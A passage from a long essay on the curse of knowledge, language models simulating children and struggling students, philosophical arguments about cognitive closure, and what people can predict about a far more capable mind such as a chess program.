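The tappers never took a turn as listeners, but they had presumably all heard someone drum out a rhythm they couldn't recognize. They still expected listeners to succeed about 20 times as often as the listeners actually did.

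People who know something tend to overestimate how much others who don't know it understand or can work out. Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*. In *Children Are Cursed* (2003), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested 3- to 5-year-olds for this bias. The children misjudged what another person knew when they knew more than that person, but not when they knew less. Younger children made this mistake more than older ones.

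Adults do better, but Birch and Bloom's *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) reported that a sensitive enough test could still reveal errors in their reasoning. Participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so a red one is now where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each of the four containers first.

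Some participants knew that the violin was now in the red container, while others knew only that Denise had moved it. This should have made no difference to where they expected Vicki to look, since she didn't know it had moved. But those who knew where it was gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking in the red container, compared with 23% from those who didn't.

The effect is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the test in seven experiments with 3,074 people. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The original *d* was 0.47, and the seven new experiments together gave 0.20. If answers followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.20 would mean that a random person who knew where the violin was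 had about a 56% chance of giving a higher estimate than a random person who didn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Some of this small difference may have another cause. In one of the experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also rated the red one higher than people who didn't know where it was (31% compared with 22%), though they had no reason to favour red. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that keeping two versions of events in mind may interfere with people's answers, and that knowing about two perspectives may change how closely they attend to Vicki's. They doubt that the effect matters much in everyday life.

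### Judging what a dog believes

People might project less of their own knowledge onto a mind that is obviously unlike theirs. Farrar and Ostojić (2018) tested this in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* They gave white adults from Britain and the United States a story about a character with a false belief. The character was a white European, a West African or a dog whose ball had moved.

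In the first experiment, participants may have assumed that the dog could smell the ball. In the other two, the containers stood behind windows, and the character had to tap or scratch on the glass in front of one of them. The table gives the *d* for each kind of character.

| Experiment | Participants | White European | West African | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
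| 3, a repeat of 2 | 744 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The bias for the dog returned in the much larger third experiment, although the second had suggested that it was entirely about smell. Across all three experiments the effect was 0.31, with no reliable difference between the characters. So knowing that a mind is very different from one's own doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias, at least when the difference is as familiar as that between a person and a dog.

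Farrar and Ostojić describe a common explanation, which the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues proposed. People first assume that the other mind is like their own, then correct this assumption in steps and tend to stop too early. If Newton's tappers started by assuming that anyone would recognise the song, their first estimate would have been 100%. The right answer was 2.5%, but they came down only to 50%, about half of the way.

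The same explanation can account for the much smaller errors about Vicki. The story tells participants exactly what she doesn't know, which makes the correction easy. Tappers know that listeners can't hear the melody, but they have to imagine the knocks without it to see how much this matters. Trying to understand an infant is more like the tappers' task, because an adult would have to set aside a whole way of perceiving. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two experiments measured different things and Newton's was much less controlled.

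### Language models that play children

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, including more descriptions of children and beginners than any teacher could read. Researchers can ask it to play a child or a beginner and compare its answers with those of real learners. This tests whether a system with a great deal of knowledge can represent someone with much less, though not whether it knows what being a beginner feels like.

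In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, play children aged 1 to 6 in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In half of the scripts, the parent tells a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to a drawer, and the parent asks where Maxi will look when he comes back. Children under 4 often say the drawer, because that's where the chocolate is.

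As the simulated children got older, they generally used longer and more complex language and gave more correct answers. Milička and colleagues conclude that the models can play down their abilities to fit a character. But GPT-4 was often right about Maxi even when playing a one-year-old. Some of its answers, such as "Cup-cup! Choco!", combined a baby's speech with the reasoning of a much older child.

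In one revealing mistake, a model playing a two-year-old answered "Cupboard!" and added a note explaining that two-year-olds don't yet understand that other people can have different beliefs. The note was accurate, but "cupboard" is the correct answer. A child who lacked this understanding would have said "drawer", so the model could describe the limitation but couldn't apply it.

The results also depended on the instructions. Some conversations began with about 100 lines of real dialogue between a parent and a child, and never mentioned the child's age. Milička and colleagues thought this was the most effective way to simulate a particular age group, but also found that GPT-4 did too well in some of these conversations.

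*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the instructions set up a character, and that characters differ in ability. It therefore objects to the word "downplay", which implies that the model is a person hiding what it can do. This view would explain why a sample of real speech can work better than a stated age, since the sample gives the model more to build the character from.

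### Lower scores and real mistakes

Teachers and test designers would like to use simulated pupils to practise lessons or find out how hard a question is. A model simulating a pupil has to do more than get a lower score. Two pupils can both get 60% on a test by making different mistakes, and a model that gave random wrong answers to 40% of the questions would match their score without resembling either of them.

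A model told to act like a weak student often doesn't score any lower. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from an American medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT, a test for university applicants. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the medical questions, GPT-5 fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, while GPT-4.1 rose from 89.5% to 90.6%.

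The models were also poor at predicting which questions students would find hard. Li and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the questions with one based on real students' results, using a measure on which 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.28. Of the hardest third of the medical questions, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten of the models. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge.

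But knowing less didn't help the models either. One of the weakest, Llama 2 7B, scored 0.04, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for the more capable GPT-5. A judge apparently needs to know enough to see what a question demands, but knowing more than that doesn't reliably help. The instructions were also brief, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that including examples of students' mistakes might have improved the results.

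Other researchers have reported similar problems. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes work in which some models told to answer as pupils of different ages did no better as older pupils than as younger ones. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) that fluent conversation can hide the problem. They want designers to specify what a simulated pupil knows, how its errors are structured, and how it changes with teaching.

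A pupil's mistakes usually have a cause, and a good simulation of a pupil should improve when a teacher addresses that cause. Take a pupil who works out 82 − 25 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column and gets 63 instead of 57. An explanation of borrowing from the tens column should help this pupil, but advice about a different mistake or being told to try again should not.

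*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models this way. On a set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91% of the time after relevant help, 89% after irrelevant help and 73% after being told only that its answer was wrong. Its score is the first rate minus the average of the other two, or 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10, where a perfectly selective pupil would score 1. The other models also tended to drop the mistake whatever the teacher said.

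This test was hard partly because the models saw the pupil's wrong answer but had to work out the misconception behind it. The scoring also assumes an ideal pupil, but real pupils sometimes correct a mistake when a teacher just tells them to look again. Further training on suitable examples raised scores by up to 0.56, so the problem isn't built into models of this kind.

Telling a model which misconception to have doesn't solve the problem either. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils whose instructions listed what they knew and what they misunderstood. In the subtraction and science lessons, most departures from those instructions showed too much ability. Usually the pupil solved a problem it should have got wrong, and sometimes it recognised its own misconception. In a lesson on simple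 addition, at most 44% of departures were of this kind. The study included only conversations with at least one departure, so its figures don't measure how often simulated pupils fail overall.

They then put models back into situations where a simulated pupil had shown too much ability. The original model repeated the failure 62% of the time when given a single subtraction question, and 70% to 90% of the time when given the earlier conversation as well, depending on how the researchers presented it. More capable models generally failed less often. Making one of them reason for longer didn't help, and it made failures slightly more common in conversations.

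Models imitate learners' mistakes better when they have evidence about real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of programming errors made by students and by GPT-4. Without guidance, GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of errors, but the mix became realistic when researchers told it which errors are common and how often students make them. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) cites a study in which models wrote mathematically sensible wrong answers for multiple-choice questions but missed real students' misconceptions.

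Several newer systems therefore avoid relying on a model to act less able than it is. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on that person's other records. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing knowledge from the model itself. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) has the model predict, as an outside observer, what a given learner will do next. In tutoring conversations, its predictions matched real errors in type, place and cause 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as those of the best competing method. These ratios don't show how often it was right, and that rate could still be low.

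Models can reproduce some real learner errors, but usually not because they were told to act weak. The methods that work best treat the learner as someone to study, and they rely on records of what learners did rather than on having experienced both sides, as Mill's judge does. In principle, a complex mind needs relatively few extra bits of information to specify a simple one, but it still has to learn what they are.

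### A mind without limits

If greater ability makes a mind a better judge, the best judge would be a mind with no limits. Philosophers of religion have asked whether a God who knows everything would know what it is like to be each creature. The question is useful even to people who don't believe in God, because such a mind would not face ordinary obstacles such as forgetting and lack of evidence.

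The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Omnisubjectivity* (2013) that such a God would know this from the inside:

1. An omniscient being knows everything there is to know.
2. Knowing that a creature is in some state is different from knowing what the state is like for that creature. Mary knew that people see red long before she knew what seeing it was like.
3. To know fully what a state is like for a creature, one has to grasp it from that creature's own point of view.
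4. An omniscient being therefore grasps every conscious state of every creature from that creature's point of view.

Zagzebski compares this to empathy. Someone who empathises with a grieving friend feels something like grief, but doesn't believe that they have lost anyone themselves. God's empathy would be complete, so God would have a perfect copy of the friend's grief while knowing it was the friend's.

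It is hard to see how God's copy of a creature's fear could be perfect. A rabbit running from a fox doesn't think about whose fear it is feeling or know that a greater mind shares it, but God is aware of both. If that awareness changes how the fear feels to God, the copy is inaccurate. A defender of Zagzebski can reply that God has this awareness alongside the copied fear, rather than as part of it. That may be possible, but human empathy is poor evidence for it, since people who empathise usually feel something milder than what the other person feels.

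David Blumenfeld had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in "On the Compatibility of the Divine Attributes" (1978). He argued that a being can fully understand fear only if it has been afraid, and that being afraid involves believing that one is in danger. An all-powerful being is never in danger, and an all-knowing one would never falsely believe that it was, so a being that was both could never be afraid and would never fully understand fear. The same goes for despair, which involves believing that one can't get what one desperately wants. Blumenfeld concluded that nothing could be both all-powerful and all-knowing, because unlimited power would prevent a being from fully understanding states that depend on weakness.

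Both of his main premises are open to doubt. Fear may not require a belief in danger, since people with a phobia of spiders can be terrified of a spider they know is harmless. Despair is a better example for him, because it is hard to imagine despairing while certain that all will be well. His other premise, that a full concept of a state requires having been in it, conflicts with David Lewis's suggestion that brain surgery could enable Mary to imagine red without ever having seen it. An all-powerful being could presumably give itself the same kind of ability.

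Neither argument directly settles what happens when the gap between two minds is smaller. Zagzebski's conclusion depends on perfect knowledge, so it gives no reason to think that a mind that merely knows much more than another will grasp the other's states from the inside. Her third premise, if true, counts against Mill's judge, because Socrates could know every fact about a pig and still not fully know what its pleasures are like unless he could also take up its point of view.

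Blumenfeld's argument, if it works, also applies in a weaker form to smaller gaps. A toddler whose father leaves the room may despair because she doesn't know he will be back in five minutes. An adult who knows this can't despair about it in the same way. But the adult has other limits and has probably despaired over something else, so they have the concept of despair and can try to imagine the toddler's.

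The difficulty would be greater for a state that depends on a limit the more capable mind has never had in any form. For example, a superintelligent system that had never forgotten anything could predict exactly when a person would lose their train of thought in the middle of a speech. If Blumenfeld is right that concepts of such states require experience, the system might still not fully understand the panic that follows.

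## Whether some thoughts are out of reach of human minds

A superintelligent system might not fully understand panic if it could never feel it. People may have a worse problem understanding the system, because it might have thoughts that no human could think, even if it explained them patiently. *Cognitive closure* is the claim that the way a kind of mind is built prevents it from grasping certain truths or concepts. Most philosophers who have argued about it were interested in the limits of science, but their arguments also apply to more capable minds.

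### Rats and prime numbers

Rats can learn to run complicated mazes for a reward, but the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says that no amount of training will teach them a prime number maze. In such a maze, according to *Cognitive Capacity*, a blog post about an interview with Chomsky, the rat would have to turn right at the second, third, fifth and seventh branches, and so on through the primes. A rat might learn the first few turns by rote, so a test would need to include branches it had never reached. Chomsky cites no experiment, though most people would expect the rat to fail.

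The argument from analogy moves from animals to humans:

1. Other animals can't grasp some truths because of how their brains work. Rats can't grasp prime numbers, and monkeys can't grasp electrons.
2. Human brains are products of evolution too.
3. Whatever structure enables a brain to think some thoughts will prevent it from thinking others.
4. There are therefore probably truths that humans can't grasp.

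Chomsky supports the third premise by comparing minds with bodies. The genes that enable humans to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects that genes that enable some kinds of thought likewise prevent others. He calls a question that a species could never answer a *mystery* for that species, and he thinks it a truism that there are mysteries for humans. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general claim in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he thought that the built-in structure of any finite mind must limit what it can represent, whether or not the mind evolved. If he was right, a superintelligent system would have limits too, though not necessarily the same ones as ours.

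An analogy of this kind can make a conclusion plausible but can't prove it. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) compares the analogy to the philosopher Thomas Reid's suggestion that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they have moons and get light from the sun.

The third premise is also weaker than it sounds, since a limit on what a brain can do isn't always a limit on what it can know. Humans can't navigate as ants and bees do, but Chomsky himself notes that people can sometimes match these feats with instruments. McGinn points out in *Brain Specialization and Cognitive Closure* that the parts of the brain are limited (the visual cortex, for instance, can't perform every mental task), but a whole can do things that none of its parts can. A logic gate in a computer chip only combines a couple of bits, yet enough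 gates, with enough memory, can carry out any computation.

McGinn is best known for applying the argument to consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that some natural property of the brain explains why it is conscious, but that humans can never form a concept of this property. In his view, introspection acquaints people with their experiences but not with how these depend on the brain, and studying the brain doesn't reveal the connection either. He admits that the long history of failure to explain consciousness only suggests, and doesn't prove, that the explanation is beyond human minds.

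### Understanding a question but not its answer

Dennett accepts that humans might never be able to understand some things. But in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Dennett (1991) objects to comparing humans with monkeys. A monkey can't understand what an electron is, but it can't understand the question either, so it isn't puzzled. Humans do understand their questions about consciousness. Dennett asks McGinn for a real example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer.

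Dennett also argues against Chomsky and Fodor from their own view that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences in their language. He asks why these wouldn't include the sentences that best explain consciousness. In a later version of the argument, he points out that among all possible books there must be a best explanation of consciousness in under 500 pages of short English sentences. But a reader could understand every sentence in that book without seeing how they fit together, and even the best book of that kind might not explain consciousness well enough.

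The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that it makes no sense to suppose that people could formulate a problem but not its solution, because understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers. This seems too strong. A five-year-old who asks why the sky is blue understands the question well enough to reject an irrelevant answer, but lacks the concepts to understand how air scatters light. The child will probably learn those concepts later, but doesn't gain them just by understanding the question.

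Demircioglu defends the analogy by separating two kinds of closure. In *linguistic* closure, a creature can't grasp something because it can't understand questions about it. In *non-linguistic* closure, the failure has nothing to do with understanding questions. Dennett himself says that a chimpanzee may easily grasp things that a dog can't. Grasping them doesn't require understanding questions, so the dog's limitation must have some other cause. Humans may have limitations of the same kind, and being able to ask questions wouldn't necessarily remove them.

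Demircioglu counts "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space–time'?" as a question about space-time. Almost anyone can understand it, but that is little evidence that they could understand the answer. He answers Dennett's objection to the analogy, but he doesn't identify anything that humans are closed to.

People may also be wrong to think they understand a question. McGinn suggests in *Interrogative Closure* that humans may be "semi-closed" to some questions, able to ask them only in a confused form, as children sometimes do. He concedes that examples are hard to give, because nobody could state the clearer version of the question.

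In his 1989 paper, McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It might see water freeze and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so it would understand the question without being able to understand the answer. Dennett asked for a real case, and one of Nagel's examples comes closer to that than this imaginary mind does.

### Thoughts that nobody could translate

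Some philosophers doubt that the idea of thoughts beyond human understanding makes sense. People often say that different cultures or periods have different *conceptual schemes*, systems of categories for organising experience, and that beliefs in one scheme may have no counterpart in another. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that this is unintelligible if it means more than ordinary differences of opinion:

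1. A creature with a different conceptual scheme would have a language that we couldn't translate, or could translate only in part.
2. To treat its sounds as a language, we have to suppose that many of its sentences are true.
3. We can say what makes a foreign sentence true only by translating it. "La neige est blanche" is true if snow is white.
4. If we could translate nothing, we would have no reason to think that the creature was speaking at all.
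5. If we could translate some of it, we would have to do so by assuming that the creature agreed with us about most things. We then couldn't tell whether the rest expressed different concepts or just different beliefs.
6. The idea of a different conceptual scheme therefore has no clear sense.

Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that arguments like this make reality depend on what humans can think. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the claim he was attacking, that nothing could exist unless someone with roughly our mental abilities could conceive of it. In *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, Thomas describes Nagel as refusing to limit reality to what humans can grasp.

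Nagel asks readers to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk, and other people can understand them, but they will never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. Now suppose they were the only people in the world. One of them might suggest that there are truths none of them could ever understand. Another could use Davidson's argument to reply that this suggestion makes no sense. The first speaker would be right, because the equations would still be true. Nagel thinks humans may be in the same position compared with a more capable mind.

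A defender of Davidson could reply that nobody in this imaginary world has the thoughts in question. Davidson denies only that there could be untranslatable languages, not that there could be undiscovered facts. But we can add some physicists to the example. The other people hear the physicists discuss the equations and can't translate what they say. These listeners still have good evidence that the discussion is meaningful speech, because the physicists use ordinary words correctly the rest of the time and build a working radio after one of these discussions.

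Davidson's fourth step may still hold for a creature that shares nothing with us and does nothing we recognise as successful. A superintelligent system built by people and trained on human writing would probably be more like the physicists. It could discuss the weather with people and then say something nobody could follow, and the results might show that what it said made sense.

Nagel's example also partly meets Dennett's challenge. Someone with a permanent mental age of nine could ask how a radio picks up voices but never be able to understand the full answer. The example doesn't show whether that person lacks a kind of thought that physicists have or just can't keep enough steps in mind.

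### Having a theory without being able to picture it

The nine-year-olds lack both the theory and the feeling that it makes sense. A mind can have one without the other, so Vlerick and Boudry distinguish two kinds of closure. *Representational closure* means being unable to represent a truth at all, even with notation, instruments and other people's help. *Psychological closure* means being unable to grasp a truth intuitively, even if one can represent it correctly.

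No one can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but it's easy to work out how many edges it has. Moving a square at right angles to itself produces a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The cube has 12 edges at the start of the move and 12 at the end, and each of its 8 corners traces out another, which makes 32. Mathematicians can calculate many other properties of a tesseract by similar reasoning.

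The calculations of quantum mechanics describe the real world. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by either of two routes. The theory gives each route an *amplitude*, a number that can be negative (or, more generally, complex). To find the probability that the particle will arrive, a physicist adds the amplitudes and squares the size of the total.

| Routes open | Total amplitude | Probability of arriving |
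|---|---|---|
| First only | ½ | ¼ |
| Second only | −½ | ¼ |
| Both | ½ − ½ = 0 | 0 |

In quantum mechanics, a particle with two possible routes to a detector can arrive a quarter of the time when only one route is open, whichever it is, but never when both are. A schoolchild can do the arithmetic, and experiments confirm predictions of this kind, but it's very hard to imagine what the particle is doing. The physicist Richard Feynman, who knew the theory as well as anyone, said that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

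Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn confuses the two kinds of closure. McGinn concludes that the correct theory of consciousness is out of reach, which is a claim about representation. But much of his evidence is that the link between brain and mind seems baffling and even eerie. Physicists discovered quantum mechanics even though it is baffling too. Vlerick and Boudry add that they have refuted only McGinn's argument and haven't shown that humans can represent everything.

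Chomsky draws a different lesson from a similar case. He thinks scientists ran into a limit of human understanding with Newton's theory of gravity. According to him, Galileo and his contemporaries thought they understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that touched each other. In Newton's theory, the sun pulls on the earth across empty space, with no parts touching. Newton himself called this idea an absurdity. In Chomsky's view, scientists then quietly lowered their aim from making sense of the world to making sense of their theories about it.

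He could agree with Vlerick and Boudry about what happened but disagree with them about how much people lost. Someone who wants to predict where a planet will be next year has lost nothing, but someone who wanted to see *why* the sun pulls on the earth may have had to accept less understanding than they hoped for. Gravity seems less absurd now than it did in Newton's time, but that could be because people understand it better or because they are used to not understanding it.

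### Notation, instruments and other people

Animals don't show what human minds can do with help. Dennett says that brains couldn't grasp even long division without something like pencil and paper. Boudry and colleagues develop this into a general reply to the analogy argument. They distinguish what a bare brain can do from what it can do with three kinds of support:

- *Notation*, especially mathematics, enables people to reason about things they can't picture. Writing also stores far more than anyone could remember.
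- *Instruments* convert things that people can't sense, such as X-rays and gravitational waves, into images or numbers that they can.
- *Collaboration* enables groups to understand things that no member understands alone. Probably no single physicist knows every detail of how researchers discovered the Higgs boson.

In one thought experiment, aliens visited the earth 40,000 years ago to report on human intelligence. They might have argued that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and so could never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, because humans came to understand it with brains that have changed little since then.

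Intuition can improve as well. Boudry and colleagues describe how physics students start out trusting the equations and later develop a sense of which answers are wrong before they can say why. Metaphors also help, and people can build new ones on old ones. An early model of the atom compared it to the solar system, which was once a strange idea itself. If human understanding has a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each advance taking more effort but progress never having to stop.

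They conclude that anyone who calls a problem an eternal mystery must show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody has done this for consciousness or anything else. But people who think humans can understand everything haven't proved their case either. The aliens' mistake shows only that one confident prediction of closure would have been wrong, and nobody can list the truths that humans have never been able to think of.

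The answer also depends on what counts as a tool. If a superintelligent system counts as one, humans with their tools can represent whatever the system can, and closure is impossible by definition. But a person could still listen to the system and understand nothing. The same problem arises with groups of people. A thousand specialists may together represent everything in a theory, but if no one can see how the parts fit together, it's not obvious that anyone understands it.

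### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further than Boudry and colleagues. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone could explain. His case starts from the fact that computers can be universal:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
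2. Thinking is a physical process, so a universal computer could carry out the thinking of any mind.
3. A person with enough time and paper can do anything that a universal computer can.
4. People can also create new explanations, and there is no limit to what these can cover.
5. A more capable mind could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and technology can increase both.

On Deutsch's view, the argument from analogy fails because a rat isn't universal, so its limits aren't evidence about a creature that is. Boudry and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare other animals to adding machines and humans to general-purpose computers.

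Chomsky replies that something can be infinite and still have limits. For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them are Greek. Humans might likewise go on finding better explanations forever and still never reach some kinds. Deutsch can answer that universality is different from endlessness, because a universal computer can run every program. But this answer is about computing rather than understanding, which is Chomsky's subject.

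A person can carry out a program by hand without understanding what it computes. Suppose an office clerk follows these instructions: "Take two numbers. Divide the larger by the smaller and write down the remainder. Cross out the larger number and repeat with the two that are left. When the remainder is 0, report the number you just divided by." Starting with 84 and 30, the clerk gets a remainder of 24. Dividing 30 by 24 leaves 6, and dividing 24 by 6 leaves 0, so the clerk reports 6. This is the largest number that divides both 84 and 30 exactly, but the clerk could do the calculation many times without knowing that.

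In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who follows written rules for handling Chinese characters so well that people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. The person doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper does understand it. Even if they're right, the person still doesn't, so someone who ran a superintelligent system by hand might produce its understanding without sharing it.

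The first three steps of Deutsch's argument therefore don't establish the fourth. Deutsch doesn't claim they do, since a laptop is a universal computer and he doesn't think it understands anything. A curious clerk, unlike a laptop, could try a few examples and work out what the instructions are for. The fourth step is that people could always do this, whatever the program. Deutsch defends it by arguing that placing part of the world beyond human explanation is no better than appealing to the supernatural. McGinn anticipated this objection. In his view, consciousness has a natural explanation that is inaccessible only to creatures like us.

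Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory can be enormous. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly one multiplication with each of them to produce a word or part of a word. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 3,000 years to do the same.

Memory may affect what a person can understand, as well as how quickly. To follow an argument, people have to see how its parts fit together, but they can keep only a few things in mind at once. They usually manage by combining several ideas into one. A mathematician, for example, thinks of "a prime number" as a single idea, without working through the definition each time. Deutsch's claim therefore depends on whether people can always form the concepts they need.

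### Whether anyone can learn a stronger set of concepts

Fodor argued in the 1970s that learning can never give people a more powerful set of concepts than they start with:

1. To learn a concept, a person has to guess what it means and test the guess against examples.
2. They have to frame the guess in concepts they already have.
3. If the guess is right, those concepts can already express what the new one does.
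4. Learning the concept therefore doesn't enable the person to think anything they couldn't think before.

Imagine a mind that can think "Ann is tall and Bob is tall" but has no concept of *every*. To learn what "Everyone is tall" means, it would have to guess that the sentence is true when each person is tall. But it can't make this guess, because "each person" already uses the missing concept.

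Dennett mocks Fodor's conclusion by saying that Aristotle must have been born with the concept of an airplane and never got round to using it. This makes Fodor's view sound absurd, but it doesn't show which premise is wrong. Fodor's claim was also only about learning, and he allowed that a brain might gain new concepts in other ways, such as by maturing or even from a blow to the head.

Susan Carey challenges the second premise in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten, but if someone asks them for three toys, they hand over a random handful. They learn what "one" means first, then "two" and "three", often with months in between. After "three" or "four", they seem to realise that they can count to find out how many things there are, and soon use larger numbers correctly.

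Carey thinks infants start with two ways of representing number. One keeps track of up to three or four individual objects, and the other roughly estimates larger amounts. Neither can represent exactly seven. Children get past this limit by learning the list of number words. At first "seven" is only a placeholder, a sound that comes after "six". Then the child notices that, for small numbers, the next word in the list means one more object. When the child extends this pattern to the whole list, "seven" gains a meaning that the child couldn't have expressed before.

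The main criticism is that this last step assumes what it should explain. Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield pointed out in 2006 that what a child knows about "one", "two" and "three" also fits a system in which the numbers eventually start again, like the hours on a clock. The child apparently needs to know already that numbers don't start again to extend the pattern correctly. Fodor's supporters similarly object that noticing the pattern means making a guess, which the child needs ideas such as *next* and *one more* to frame.

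There is also evidence that children grasp the general rule later than Carey suggests. In 2012, Kathryn Davidson, Katherine Eng and David Barner reported that many children who can count out the right number of objects don't know that adding one object to a larger set moves the count to the next number word. Placeholders could still help these children learn the rule, but more slowly and in smaller steps.

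This dispute is partly about what it means to already have a concept. If people count as having every concept they could build from their existing ones, Fodor is probably right, but his conclusion isn't very pessimistic, because those concepts include ones that no one has thought of yet. His argument would imply a limit on human thought only if some concepts can't be built from the ones people start with, and he doesn't show that any such concepts exist.

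### What to expect from a far more capable mind

These positions lead to different expectations about what would happen if a superintelligent system tried its best to teach people what it knew.

| Position | What people should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Closure (Chomsky, McGinn) | On some subjects, no amount of teaching helps | People eventually learn ideas that seemed permanently beyond them |
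| Davidson | Anything they can recognise as its thought, they can largely translate | It says things that nobody can translate but that clearly lead to success |
| Nagel | It may have thoughts that they can never share, and they may have good reason to believe so | They turn out to be able to follow everything it says |
| Boudry and colleagues | They can use some of its theories without finding them intuitive, and progress gets slower but doesn't stop | Progress stops completely, whatever tools they use |
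| Deutsch | They can understand any explanation, given enough time and memory | They have plenty of both and still make no progress |
| Fodor | They learn only what they can express by combining concepts they already have | They learn a concept that can't be built in this way |
| Carey | They can gain new concepts by first learning to use symbols they don't understand | They use the symbols fluently but never learn what they mean |

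It would be easier to show that people can understand an idea than to show that they can't. One person learning it would be enough to show that they can, but if a thousand people failed, they may only have needed a better teacher or another year. Someone with only one lifetime to learn in might not be able to tell whether an idea is beyond human minds, as Chomsky's view allows, or would just take longer to learn, as Deutsch's view implies.

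Carey's account gives some reason to hope that humans could learn ideas now beyond them, even if her critics are right about the details. Children learn the list of number words from adults who already understand numbers and can correct them for years while they practise. Human scientists have never had such a teacher for ideas that no human understands. A superintelligent system could be that teacher and design the symbols and exercises, and researchers have already tried a modest version of this with chess programs.

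## What people can predict, check and learn about a more capable system

People have decades of experience with chess programs that play better than they do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and today's programs are far stronger than any human player. Even so, a spectator who barely knows the rules can predict that the program will beat a human. A good player can check some of its moves by playing them out, and a very good one may be able to learn from them.

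### Predicting the result but not the moves

Vinge once tried to write a story about a mind much more intelligent than any human's. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's account of the letter. The article is from Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, set out many of his ideas.

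An author who knew exactly what a cleverer character would do in every situation would be as clever as the character. Similarly, anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that the person has no machine to help, since someone with a copy of the program could run it. The principle still allows for predicting some of the moves, such as an obvious recapture.

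Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would look for moves that led to a win. Yudkowsky shows how much this knowledge adds with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

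The spectator should also react differently to a surprising move depending on which program makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, it has probably found something the spectator missed, so its chances of winning are better than the spectator thought, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Chess organisations use the Elo rating system to turn players' past results into forecasts. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

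1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>),

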